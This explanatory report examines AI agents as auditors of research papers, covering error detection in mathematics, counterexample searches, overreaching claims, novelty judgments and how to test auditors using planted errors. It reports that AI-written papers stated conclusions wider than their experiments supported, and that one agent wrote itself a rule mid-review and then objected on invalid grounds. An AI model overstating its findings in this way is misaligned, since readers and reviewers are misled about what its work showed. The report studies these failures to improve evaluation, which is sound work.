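OSVerify, another auditing agent, uses one agent to propose errors and a second to try to validate them, so mistaken objections may be dropped before they reach the author. Liu (2026), who describes OSVerify as one of his group's systems, gives an example from number theory in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex had found no error in a paper over 12 rounds of checking. OSVerify then found one and suggested fixes, even though it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the one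 in Codex.

OSVerify also found mistakes in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI's release. The results are promising, but Liu selected them as case studies, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. A mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, and may be easy to fix.

Working mathematicians report similar successes. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five by hand. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had long doubted. The sample was small, and nobody knows how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

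AI auditors can also review long manuscripts quickly. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, also appeared online. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

A counterexample is often the most useful finding an agent can return, because a person can check it without following the agent's reasoning. But it may refute only a conjecture's wording. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on randomly chosen conjectures and found some counterexamples so simple that the people who posed the conjectures had almost certainly meant to exclude them. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. The models sometimes wrote that they had refuted the conjecture only "exactly as stated"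 and suggested a corrected version. An auditor should report such a case as a problem with the wording, separately from any problem with the idea.

### How many new papers have false theorems?

Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives figures from a larger search for counterexamples. Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena, a project that evaluates language models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and try to refute them with explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified its severity:

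| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal wording fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The share of papers with major problems fell by about three quarters between the earlier and later groups. Major problems appeared in 39 of the earlier papers but only two of the 137 later ones, so the later rate is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Still, at the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had major problems, and a result as low as two would be unlikely by chance. Minor errors also fell by almost half, which makes a real change more believable.

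Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation for the fall is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they now do this before posting a paper. If he is right, the fall would be good news for readers.

His other explanation is that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model helped write. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged using AI, so GPT-6.1 Sol could be finding fewer errors even if the papers contain as many as before. Both explanations could be partly true, and the figures can't separate them. Mathematicians could help do so by checking a sample of papers from each period without seeing the model's verdicts.

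A search for counterexamples also can't detect an invalid proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. The 1.46% therefore covers only false theorems that the model refuted, and the share of papers with a seriously flawed proof could be higher.

### What mathematicians still do

Mathematicians still have to confirm that a formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult theorem in quantum computing theory. A tool confirmed that the proved theorem matched a separate copy of the formal statement. One of the mathematicians who originally proved the theorem and the project team then read the statement and every definition it depends on, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions.

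Checking whether formal statements match the original papers is hard to do at scale. Google DeepMind has used AI to formalize thousands of research papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. Lean's kernel has checked the code, but according to the project's website, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the statements' faithfulness to the papers still requires "human verification".

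Experts can also disagree about a statement after reading it. In August 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-checked counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much certain algebras reveal about the groups used to build them. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that within a day a critic argued that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. The dispute was unresolved four weeks later. It was about whether the formal definitions described the right groups, which rerunning Lean's kernel couldn't settle.

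Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code because, as Torres reports, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community could certify the result in a day, but finding and explaining the main ideas may take years.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof is most valuable when people can use it to do more mathematics. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about the problem, and nine mathematicians then wrote a shorter version of the argument that people could follow. Other mathematicians have since built on the result. By contrast, Avigad and colleagues say that most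 of the papers in OpenAI's October release are "impenetrable", which makes it hard to see where else the papers' methods might work.

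## Judging scope, method, novelty and importance

A paper can pass every check described so far and still claim too much, misinterpret its results, repeat old work or answer a question that hardly anyone needed answered. An auditor can seldom settle these matters by recomputation, so the verdict depends more on who judges and what standard they apply.

### Claims wider than the evidence

Nguyen and Bagci had two people audit five finished papers by hand to see which errors automatic checks miss. ScientistCrew had written two, and a single Claude Code agent had written the other three. The auditors checked 618 numbers and found one wrong, a p-value that the results didn't reproduce. In one of 82 citing sentences, the citation only partly supported the sentence. The most common error was overreach, in five of 179 sentences making claims.

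ScientistCrew's paper on mislabeled training data said that label errors lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression. The single agent's paper on the same study made an even broader claim, about "simple classifiers". Another paper said that a score "does not improve", which was true on average, but its own table contained an exception.

Sentences like these are easy to miss because they read like fair summaries and may even be true. Mislabeled data could well hurt other linear classifiers, such as linear support vector machines, but this study did not test any.

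ScientistCrew's claim auditor missed the problem because it relied on the claim ledger. It matched the sentence about linear classifiers to a ledger entry about logistic regression, confirmed that the data supported the entry, and passed the sentence without comparing the two wordings. When Nguyen and Bagci gave the same auditor the finished paper without the ledger, it had no approved claim to match, so it had to compare the sentence directly with the experiment, and it flagged the sentence.

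Nguyen and Bagci then changed the auditor's instructions. It now begins by writing down what the study did not test, and it must report on every sentence that uses one of those terms or a universal word such as "all". They ran the old and new versions on the five papers, along with a simple program that searches for the listed terms. They left out one claim on which the two people had disagreed:

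| Check | Overreaching sentences caught | Acceptable sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 | 11% |
| Auditor that lists what was not tested | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 | 16% |
| Program that searches for the listed terms | 2 of 5 | 12 of 173 | 14% |

Only four of the new auditor's 25 flags pointed to real overreach. Its false-alarm rate was a moderate 12%, but overreach was so rare that false alarms outnumbered correct flags by about five to one. The flags would still save a person time, since reading the 25 flagged sentences instead of all 178 would catch four of the five errors. Letting an agent rewrite every flagged sentence seems less wise, because it would add unneeded qualifications to 21 of them.

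The improvement from three to four is a single sentence, and Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences the original auditor had missed. They say the result indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

The original auditor had looked much better on planted errors. Nguyen and Bagci widened six claims in one paper, and the auditor flagged all six in each of three runs, with only two false alarms in 57 checks of unchanged sentences. But the planted errors were more obvious. One edit changed "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate", which contradicts the results. Nothing in the results contradicts the phrase "linear classifiers", so an auditor has to notice that evidence is missing.

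### Method and interpretation

A claim can stay within the scope of the study and still rest on a faulty method or a misreading of the results. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and agents find such problems in 72 data-analysis projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. Each project modeled a process that can be observed only indirectly, such as an epidemic known from reported cases.

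About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Lee and colleagues gave the same projects to four agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions. The agents could read and run the code.

On average, each agent found between 32% and 36% of the problems that people had raised. Most of the agents' findings did not appear in the human reviews.

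The agents were good at spotting code that ran normally but computed the wrong thing. In one epidemic project, the code used the number of people currently infected where it should have used the number of new cases in each reporting period. All four agents caught the mistake. The human reviewers noticed that the model fitted badly and suspected its treatment of noise, but they didn't find the cause.

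People raised 271 problems that all four agents missed. Lee and colleagues had Claude sort them by theme:

| Theme | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | A report on California and Texas didn't describe the epidemic in either state |
| Statistical interpretation | 77 | A report misread what a flat likelihood curve meant |
| Presentation | 60 | A plot labeled "differenced data" used the logarithm of the data |
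| How to improve the model | 40 | A weekly pattern in COVID data called for a different model of reporting |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 | A sudden spike in cases came from a reporting backlog |

The flat curve illustrates the difference between checking a calculation and interpreting it. A profile likelihood plots how well a model can fit the data at each value of one parameter, after adjusting all the others. The curve can be flat even when the fitting works perfectly. If the data determine only the sum of two parameters, for example, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. One report attributed a flat curve to a failure of the fitting procedure or to the shape of the likelihood, but the correct conclusion may be that the data can't determine the parameter.

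Some of the agents' misses may have come from the test setup. A human reviewer explained the spike in cases by finding a news story about a facility that had reported about 12,000 cases at once. The agents couldn't have found it because they had no internet access. But the lack of access doesn't explain why they missed problems of interpretation, since they had the report, data and code they needed to find those.

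The agents' instructions affected what they looked for but had no clear effect on how many of the human reviewers' problems they found. An agent with a checklist based on published advice about the kind of model the projects used, plus a separate reference file of course materials, criticized the lack of a comparison with simpler models in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester. The agent with no checklist never raised this as a major finding. But only that agent noticed that one project included code to add immigration to its epidemic model but never rebuilt the model, so the "with immigration" version almost certainly ran without it. An auditor could try to get both benefits by making one pass with a checklist and another without.

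Lee and colleagues confirmed selected AI findings by hand but didn't check them all, so the agents' false-alarm rate is unknown. Some findings were partly wrong. All four agents correctly objected that one project had mislabeled a rough plot as a profile likelihood, but they exaggerated how much this mattered. Another agent wrote itself a rule during one review, then applied it to a new project and objected to a comparison for an invalid reason.

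The overlap figures also depend on an AI system that matched the two sets of comments. When the researchers checked a sample of its matches, 75% were clearly right and 7.4% were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and newer AI reviewers can raise at least some objections about narrative. For instance, ScientistCrew's reviewers gave a low score to the computer-vision paper with 926 correct numbers. One reason was that its abstract dwelt on the testing procedure and omitted the plainest result, which was that with only 25 labeled images, every method that kept a pretrained model unchanged beat the two that retrained one.

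### Finding prior work and comparing with it

Judging novelty requires finding earlier work and comparing the new work with it. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewers, notes that a ranked list of related papers leaves the technical comparison to the reader. Papers on the same task may use different methods, and papers that use different terms may describe nearly the same mechanism.

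Agents are already useful for searching the literature. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across many publications, and a website now tracks which are still open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 helped find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and partial progress on ten others.

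An incomplete search can make an old result look new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reviews work on Erdős problems that AI did without significant human involvement. It counts 57 cases in which nobody has found comparable literature and 24 in which people found it only afterward. In a separate screening of 700 problems listed as open, researchers classed 13 as addressed. Eight of those already had published solutions, and the solutions to the other five seemed new.

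An agent can prove that a result is old by producing the earlier paper, but no search can prove that a result is new. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that "new" means only that nobody found the result in the literature they could reach, which may exclude papers behind paywalls. This limit can distort reviewers' scores. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, both human and AI reviewers scored better on evidence when they called a contribution novel, because a search that found no close match counted as support, while a verdict of "not novel" required a specific earlier paper.

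Correct results can also lead to disputes over novelty. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians complained that two of OpenAI's results used recent ideas without properly citing them. The company had announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and it later corrected that wording. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a mathematician's account, describes a manuscript that presented one technique as its first innovation without citing a ten-year-old preprint that had already used it. Proof checkers can't catch this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

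Models do much worse at judging novelty, even when they don't have to search. Schopf and Färber (2026, *Is this Idea Novel?*) collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They converted the reviewers' novelty ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They then gave seven models each test idea with the titles and abstracts of related papers.

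The models usually gave sensible reasons. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the known elements that reviewers had pointed out, according to another model that compared the explanations. But its ratings were poor. Its F1, averaged over the five ratings, was 0.17, the best of any model tested but below the roughly 0.19 expected from picking ratings at random. Its ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, whereas always answering 3 would have been off by 0.86.

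None of the models correctly identified any idea rated 1. They mostly answered 3 or 4, and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same pattern in later tests on this benchmark. One reason may be that identifying the old parts of an idea doesn't determine how many points to deduct for them. The reviewers' ratings covered significance as well as novelty, which makes them harder to reproduce by comparing an idea with earlier work.

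Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, made the task easier by using only clear cases, which were ICLR papers from 2026 whose reviewers agreed on whether the contribution was original. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average F1 of 0.81. The others scored between 0.61 and 0.75.

Those scores are better than guessing, but small changes to the prompt could reverse a model's answer. In another test, the researchers paired an original human idea with one from an older AI model and asked models which was novel. One version of the prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Deleting that sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer on 55.8% of the pairs and reduced its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points.

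The labels for the AI-generated ideas rest on the assumption that these ideas were less novel than highly rated conference papers. A computer science professor who judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources agreed with the label every time. Even if some labels are wrong, the instability remains, because opposite answers about the same pair can't both be right.

More searching did not reliably help. Giving the models five related abstracts raised the scores of some but not others. Sternlicht and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, search the web without limit. It scored 0.78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with only five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

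In one case, retrieving earlier papers made a model's verdict on novelty worse. The model had first agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Both papers were relevant, but neither contained the combination, so the model still had to judge whether combining the concepts was a real advance.

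AI judges' novelty ratings can also depend on who wrote the idea. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that AI judges rated research questions written by models as highly novel and strongly preferred them to questions written by people. Experts in the field preferred the human questions, which they considered broader and less obvious. AI reviewers also disagree with one another. In *PRISM*, one AI reviewer called contributions novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, while another did so in 41% and people did so in 62%.

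For now, an auditor would do better to ask an agent for a comparison with earlier work than for a novelty score, and to let a person judge how much the differences matter. *NoveltyScope* produces such comparisons and checks its quotations against the source text.

### Importance and research direction

Judging importance is harder still, because even a correct and new result may not be worth much. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was fitted to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The papers' original authors then reviewed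 what the agents wrote.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed computing problems and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make them more appealing. But the human authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both, citing poorly chosen data, unsupported conclusions and writing that was hard to follow.

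The original authors considered the agents' early ideas reasonable, and some resembled their own, but the agents gave up on these ideas too quickly. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours before its first deadline on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the human authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

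Each agent also received AI reviews of its drafts from outside reviewing tools and from a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. The separate agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its comments often matched those of the human experts. For example, it objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that no method could succeed.

The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. That is the right way to fix overreach, but it can make a paper less important. A finding that no detector works would be major if true, whereas a finding that six detectors failed the paper's own tests is easier to support but few readers would need to know it. The agents could have designed a stronger test or returned to an earlier idea, but one of the human authors observed that their hypotheses instead "grew narrower and less interesting".

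The AI reviews made it hard to see which problems mattered most, because the agents gave them all similar weight. The human experts considered the choice of data one of the most serious problems, but the AI reviews listed it among many minor complaints. The separate agent usually answered "weak reject", which suggests that a paper needs revision, when the human experts thought the paper should clearly be rejected. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

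These AI reviewers correctly rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Researchers would have to include some good papers to test whether the AI reviewers can recognize important work.

The study covered only two projects. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and these reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also required the agents to produce a paper, so the agents could not give up. They disclose that some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but more capable models have appeared since.

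Mathematicians face the same question when they choose which problems to give to AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. The unit distance conjecture was a notable exception. The number of problems solved is therefore a poor measure of importance. To create a better test, the mathematician who runs the Erdős website selected open problems that looked especially difficult and interesting. He included many with no prize and left out some with large prizes. He accepts that a few may turn out to have easy solutions, so his choices are partly predictions.

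### Two reasons to ask a person

People may need to answer a question because AI auditors can't yet answer it reliably. For example, an auditor may misread a flat likelihood curve, but the curve has a correct interpretation that a better auditor could learn to give.

People may also need to answer some questions because they are entitled to choose the standard the work must meet. Suppose an AI auditor estimates that a program will give a wrong result once in 10,000 uses. A game developer might accept that risk, while a hospital using the program to calculate doses might not. A more accurate auditor could improve the estimate, but its accuracy wouldn't entitle it to decide how much risk patients should face.

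One journal may want surprising results, while another may prefer careful replications of old ones. An agent can predict which papers the editors will like, but the editors decide what their journal should publish. When researchers ask a model whether an idea is "novel enough" without defining the term, the standard for novelty depends partly on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Many questions combine both reasons, so it helps to separate setting a standard from applying it. A journal could decide that authors must name the methods they tested and may not generalize to a whole class of methods. An agent could then check every submission for violations, and people would settle only the unclear cases.

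Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a field should state openly when it keeps people involved as a matter of policy and give the reason. Otherwise, people might defend a policy by saying that AI is incapable, and lose the argument when a better model arrives. They propose moving a type of question to agents when audits of the field's own work, using the current model, show that agents judge it no worse than people do. The table applies that idea to the questions in this section:

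| Question | What would justify giving it to agents | What people would still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Does a claim go beyond what was tested? | Good detection on papers that nobody used to design the auditor | How much generalization to allow |
| Has somebody published this before? | Samples in which experts rarely find earlier work that the agent missed | Which sources a search must cover |
| Do the results mean what the authors think? | Agents that find most of the errors of interpretation that experts find | How much uncertainty to accept |
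| Is the difference from earlier work substantial? | Verdicts that agree with experts and don't change with the wording | How large a difference counts as new |
| Will the result matter? | Predictions that later events confirm | Which goals research should serve |

Searching for prior work is the task closest to moving from people to agents, because experts can check a sample of an agent's searches. Checking for overreach may follow, since the auditor can compare each sentence with a list of what the study didn't test. Judging whether a difference is substantial will probably take longer, because a change of wording can easily reverse the verdict.

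Predictions of importance are the slowest to test. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing them with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated a result. That can take years, and by then newer models will have replaced the one that made the predictions. Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing new models on old papers whose influence is already known, but only if the models had not learned about that influence in training. Gusev and Bernal Neira would also give a question back to people if a later audit showed that agents had become worse at answering it.

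## Testing whether an auditor can tell sound work from polished but flawed work

People have to test an AI auditor on work whose flaws are already known before they rely on it to answer a question. For AI-written work, the test also has to account for polish (fluency, layout and confident presentation), because an agent can write up a broken experiment as smoothly as a sound one. An auditor that treats rough writing as a sign of error might do well on students' first drafts but badly on polished, flawed papers, which are the ones it most needs to check.

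### Building the test

A fair test has five steps:

1. Collect work that is sound, as far as experts can tell.
2. Make a flawed twin of each item by planting an error and leaving everything else alone.
3. Make a plain and a polished version of both twins, so that polish varies independently of soundness.
4. Show the auditor one version at a time, with no sign of which version it is.
5. Score what the auditor found as well as its verdict.

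Pairing a piece of work with a twin, a copy that has a planted error, is useful because experts sometimes overlook mistakes in the original. The twin also contains any mistake they missed, so a consistent difference in how the auditor treats the two must come from the planted error.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, made three flawed copies of each of 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and kept one unaltered copy of each. The preprints were newer than the training data of every model they used, so no model had already read the originals. An agent planted up to four errors in each flawed copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as an abstract that contradicts the body. Each of the 357 errors was subtle, clear or blatant.

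Some edits don't produce a real flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues had a program check each edit before accepting it. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in machine-learning experiments, has people check the edits. Each person sees the original and altered designs side by side and picks the sounder one or answers "unclear". The person then learns what the flaw was and rates it valid, ambiguous or invalid. This should remove edits that are harmless or debatable.

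It also makes sense to put a harmless edit of similar length in the sound twin. Otherwise, an auditor could score well by noticing which passages look edited.

A model that polishes a paragraph might accidentally drop a caveat or round a number, making the paragraph less sound as well as better written. Nguyen and Bagci faced a similar problem when they had a model delete single numbers from sentences. They required each rewrite to keep every other number and gave up on a sentence after three failed attempts. A tester could apply the same rule to polishing and have a person confirm that the claims and caveats are unchanged.

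The tester should start a new session for each copy and use neutral file names so that the auditor can't tell which version is which. Internet access is a risk because the auditor might find the original. The coding agent Claude Code, one of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, had access to arXiv, which had the unaltered papers. Its logs from the astrophysics test show that it didn't retrieve any papers.

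The last step, scoring the findings, guards against right answers for wrong reasons. An auditor might reject a flawed paper because it dislikes the title, and a tester who looked only at the verdict would count this as a success. But deciding whether a finding refers to the planted error takes a rule, and the rule can be wrong. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an experiment with 150 planted errors, five in each of 30 pieces of work. The scoring program gave each finding points for how well it matched an error:

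- 3 points for naming the right line, or 1 point for a line within five of it
- up to 4 points, depending on how many of the error's keywords the finding contained
- 1 point for naming the right type of error

A finding counted as a catch if it scored at least 2 points, so naming the right line was enough, even if the complaint was mistaken. Findings that matched no planted error counted as false alarms, even when they correctly identified a mistake in the original, which can make an auditor's precision look worse than it is.

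Zubeldia and colleagues instead asked three models from different companies whether each review had found the error, and took the majority answer. All three agreed 93.5% of the time. Agreement doesn't prove they were right, though, and a person checked their judgments for only one paper.

### Separating polish from soundness

Suppose that an imaginary auditor flags papers at these rates:

| | Plain | Polished |
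|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80% | 40% |
| Sound | 40% | 10% |

A tester who compares plain flawed papers with polished sound ones will see a gap of 70 percentage points (80 − 10) and conclude that the auditor is excellent. It's easy to do this by accident, for example by using rejected drafts as the flawed papers and prize-winning papers as the sound ones. If the tester instead compares polished flawed papers with plain sound ones, there will be no gap (40 − 40), and the tester will conclude that the auditor is useless.

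Both testers changed polish and soundness at the same time. To measure the effect of a flaw, they need to compare papers with the same level of polish. A flaw adds 40 points among plain papers (80 − 40) and 30 among polished ones (40 − 10). To measure the effect of polish, they need to compare papers that are equally sound. Polishing removes 40 points among flawed papers (80 − 40) and 30 among sound ones (40 − 10). This auditor therefore responds as strongly to polish as it does to flaws.

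Only the right-hand column applies to a team that audits AI-written papers, because nearly all of them are polished. The team can expect the auditor to catch 40% of flawed papers, half the rate in a test on plain papers. The false-alarm rate would also be lower, at 10%, which might make the auditor seem more careful when it is only flagging fewer papers.

### How many items, and how many of them flawed

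Tests usually contain a much larger share of flawed items than ordinary work does. Take an auditor that is right about 96.5% of flawed claims and 96.5% of sound ones, roughly as accurate as the best auditor in the DiscoveryAgent benchmark, where half the claims were flawed. On 10,000 claims, it would do as follows:

| | Half are flawed | 2% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed claims caught | 4,825 of 5,000 | 193 of 200 |
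| Sound claims flagged | 175 of 5,000 | 343 of 9,800 |
| Precision | 4,825 of 5,000 flags (96.5%) | 193 of 536 flags (36%) |

The auditor is equally accurate in both columns, but when only 2% of claims are flawed, nearly two thirds of its flags are wrong. Catching all 200 flawed claims would raise precision only to 37%, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 3.5% to 1% would raise it to 66%. When errors are rare, the developers of an auditor gain much more from avoiding false alarms than from catching the last few errors.

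Small tests can also make an auditor look better than it is. If an auditor catches all five errors in a test, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate extends down to about 48%. This is because an auditor that catches each error independently with probability *p* catches all *n* errors with probability *p*ⁿ, and 0.48⁵ is about 2.5%, which is the share a 95% interval leaves out at each end.

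An auditor would have to catch 36 errors in a row to bring the lower end of the confidence interval for its detection rate to 90%. By the same reasoning, it would have to pass about 370 sound items without flagging any to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, and few tests include that many.

Errors in the same paper aren't fully independent, because a paper that confuses an auditor once may confuse it again. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated margins of error by treating each paper, rather than each error, as the unit. They had about 45 errors of each type in each field, and many of the detection rates are still uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points in either direction.

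### Planted errors and natural ones

Testers know exactly where a planted error is, but it may not resemble the errors that people and agents make. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that planting errors in clinical trials "has little in common with typical paper review in life sciences". The objection is more serious for peer review, which also considers what a paper contributes, than for an audit that looks for specific faults. It still matters for an audit if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

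In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a dataset of 83 published papers containing 91 naturally occurring errors serious enough to lead to a published correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its findings matched a known error. The other models scored near zero. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again.

The SPOT scores are out of date because current models are far more capable. The dataset also shows the limits of using natural errors, since corrections and retractions cover only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. Some of o3's other findings may have been real errors that nobody had reported, in which case its true precision was above 6.1%. A newer model might also have an unfair advantage if its training data included the correction notices.

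Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PaperAudit-Bench*, used planted errors instead. They started with 220 papers that three machine-learning conferences had selected for talks in 2025, because they assumed such papers contain few obvious mistakes. Several models each made their own flawed versions, planting 10 to 20 errors per paper. On average, more than 10 errors per paper survived quality control. Many of the errors can be found only by comparing distant parts of a paper, such as a claim in the abstract with a result in the experiments.

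On the 46 papers from one of the conferences, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the planted errors in a single pass. That is more than twice o3's rate on SPOT, but the models, papers and types of error all differed. *SciCoQA* provides better evidence that natural errors are harder to find, because the same model did much worse on real discrepancies than on synthetic ones.

How hard a planted error is to find also depends on which model planted it. When models checked the papers section by section, they found 62% of the errors planted by GPT-5 but only 43% of those planted by Grok-4. Models also tended to be more precise on errors they had planted themselves. A tester should have several models plant errors and not judge a model only on errors it planted itself.

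Tu and colleagues found that overstated claims were generally harder to detect than contradictions, logical flaws and missing disclosures. This fits the results for ScientistCrew's claim auditor.

Some omissions can be especially hard for AI auditors to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test that only changes numbers and sentences would not reveal this weakness. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it isn't clear how much sound material the best system also flagged.

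Training on planted errors may teach a model to recognize a particular test's errors. Tu and colleagues report that small models trained on their dataset became competitive at detecting errors. But when Zubeldia and colleagues ran a small model from that project on their own planted errors, it caught only 2.3% of them in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. The model's limited capability could explain part of this result. Even so, a team choosing an auditor should test it on errors from a source that its developers didn't use.

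Planted errors are still the most practical way to compare auditors, because a tester can make hundreds of them and control their type and severity. The tester can then use a smaller set of natural errors to check whether the auditor that did best on planted errors also does best on natural ones.

### What twelve AI reviewers caught

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve AI reviewers on their flawed copies. For several models, they compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of detailed instructions. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, in which separate agents use models from three companies to check citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. The table shows the share of planted errors that ten of the reviewers caught:

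| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 29% | 34% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61% | 73% |
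| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 41% | Not tested |

The instructions mattered almost as much as the model. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, could execute programs with either set of instructions. Given the one-sentence request, it read the astrophysics papers and replied without running anything, and it caught fewer errors than Opus did without tools. Given the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer scripts, and its detection rate doubled. A published detection rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of tools, and an organization that prompts the same model differently may get a very different result.

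The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. For general errors, though, "subtle" includes typing mistakes, which an auditor could reasonably ignore.

The results also varied by field. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. One reason is that general knowledge was enough to spot 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, but only four of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better. Skepthical, which has to read each cited paper, caught 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning. A team in a small or unfamiliar field should be wary of results from machine learning, where researchers test AI reviewers most often.

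Zubeldia and colleagues report "false-positive rates" below 10% for most systems, meaning that a panel of models or a mechanical check judged fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers clearly false. The false-alarm rate is a different measure and could be much higher. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Three were judged clearly false, and the rest were either confirmed or ambiguous.

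Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. For the leading systems combined, 30% of these objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. A person with limited time might therefore recheck the mathematical objections first.

Skepthical's developers ran this comparison, but they had finalized the tested version before the astrophysics papers were posted. Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics shrank from nine points to two, which is within the margin of error, when GPT-5.5 had a shorter version of the instructions.

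### Does published mean sound?

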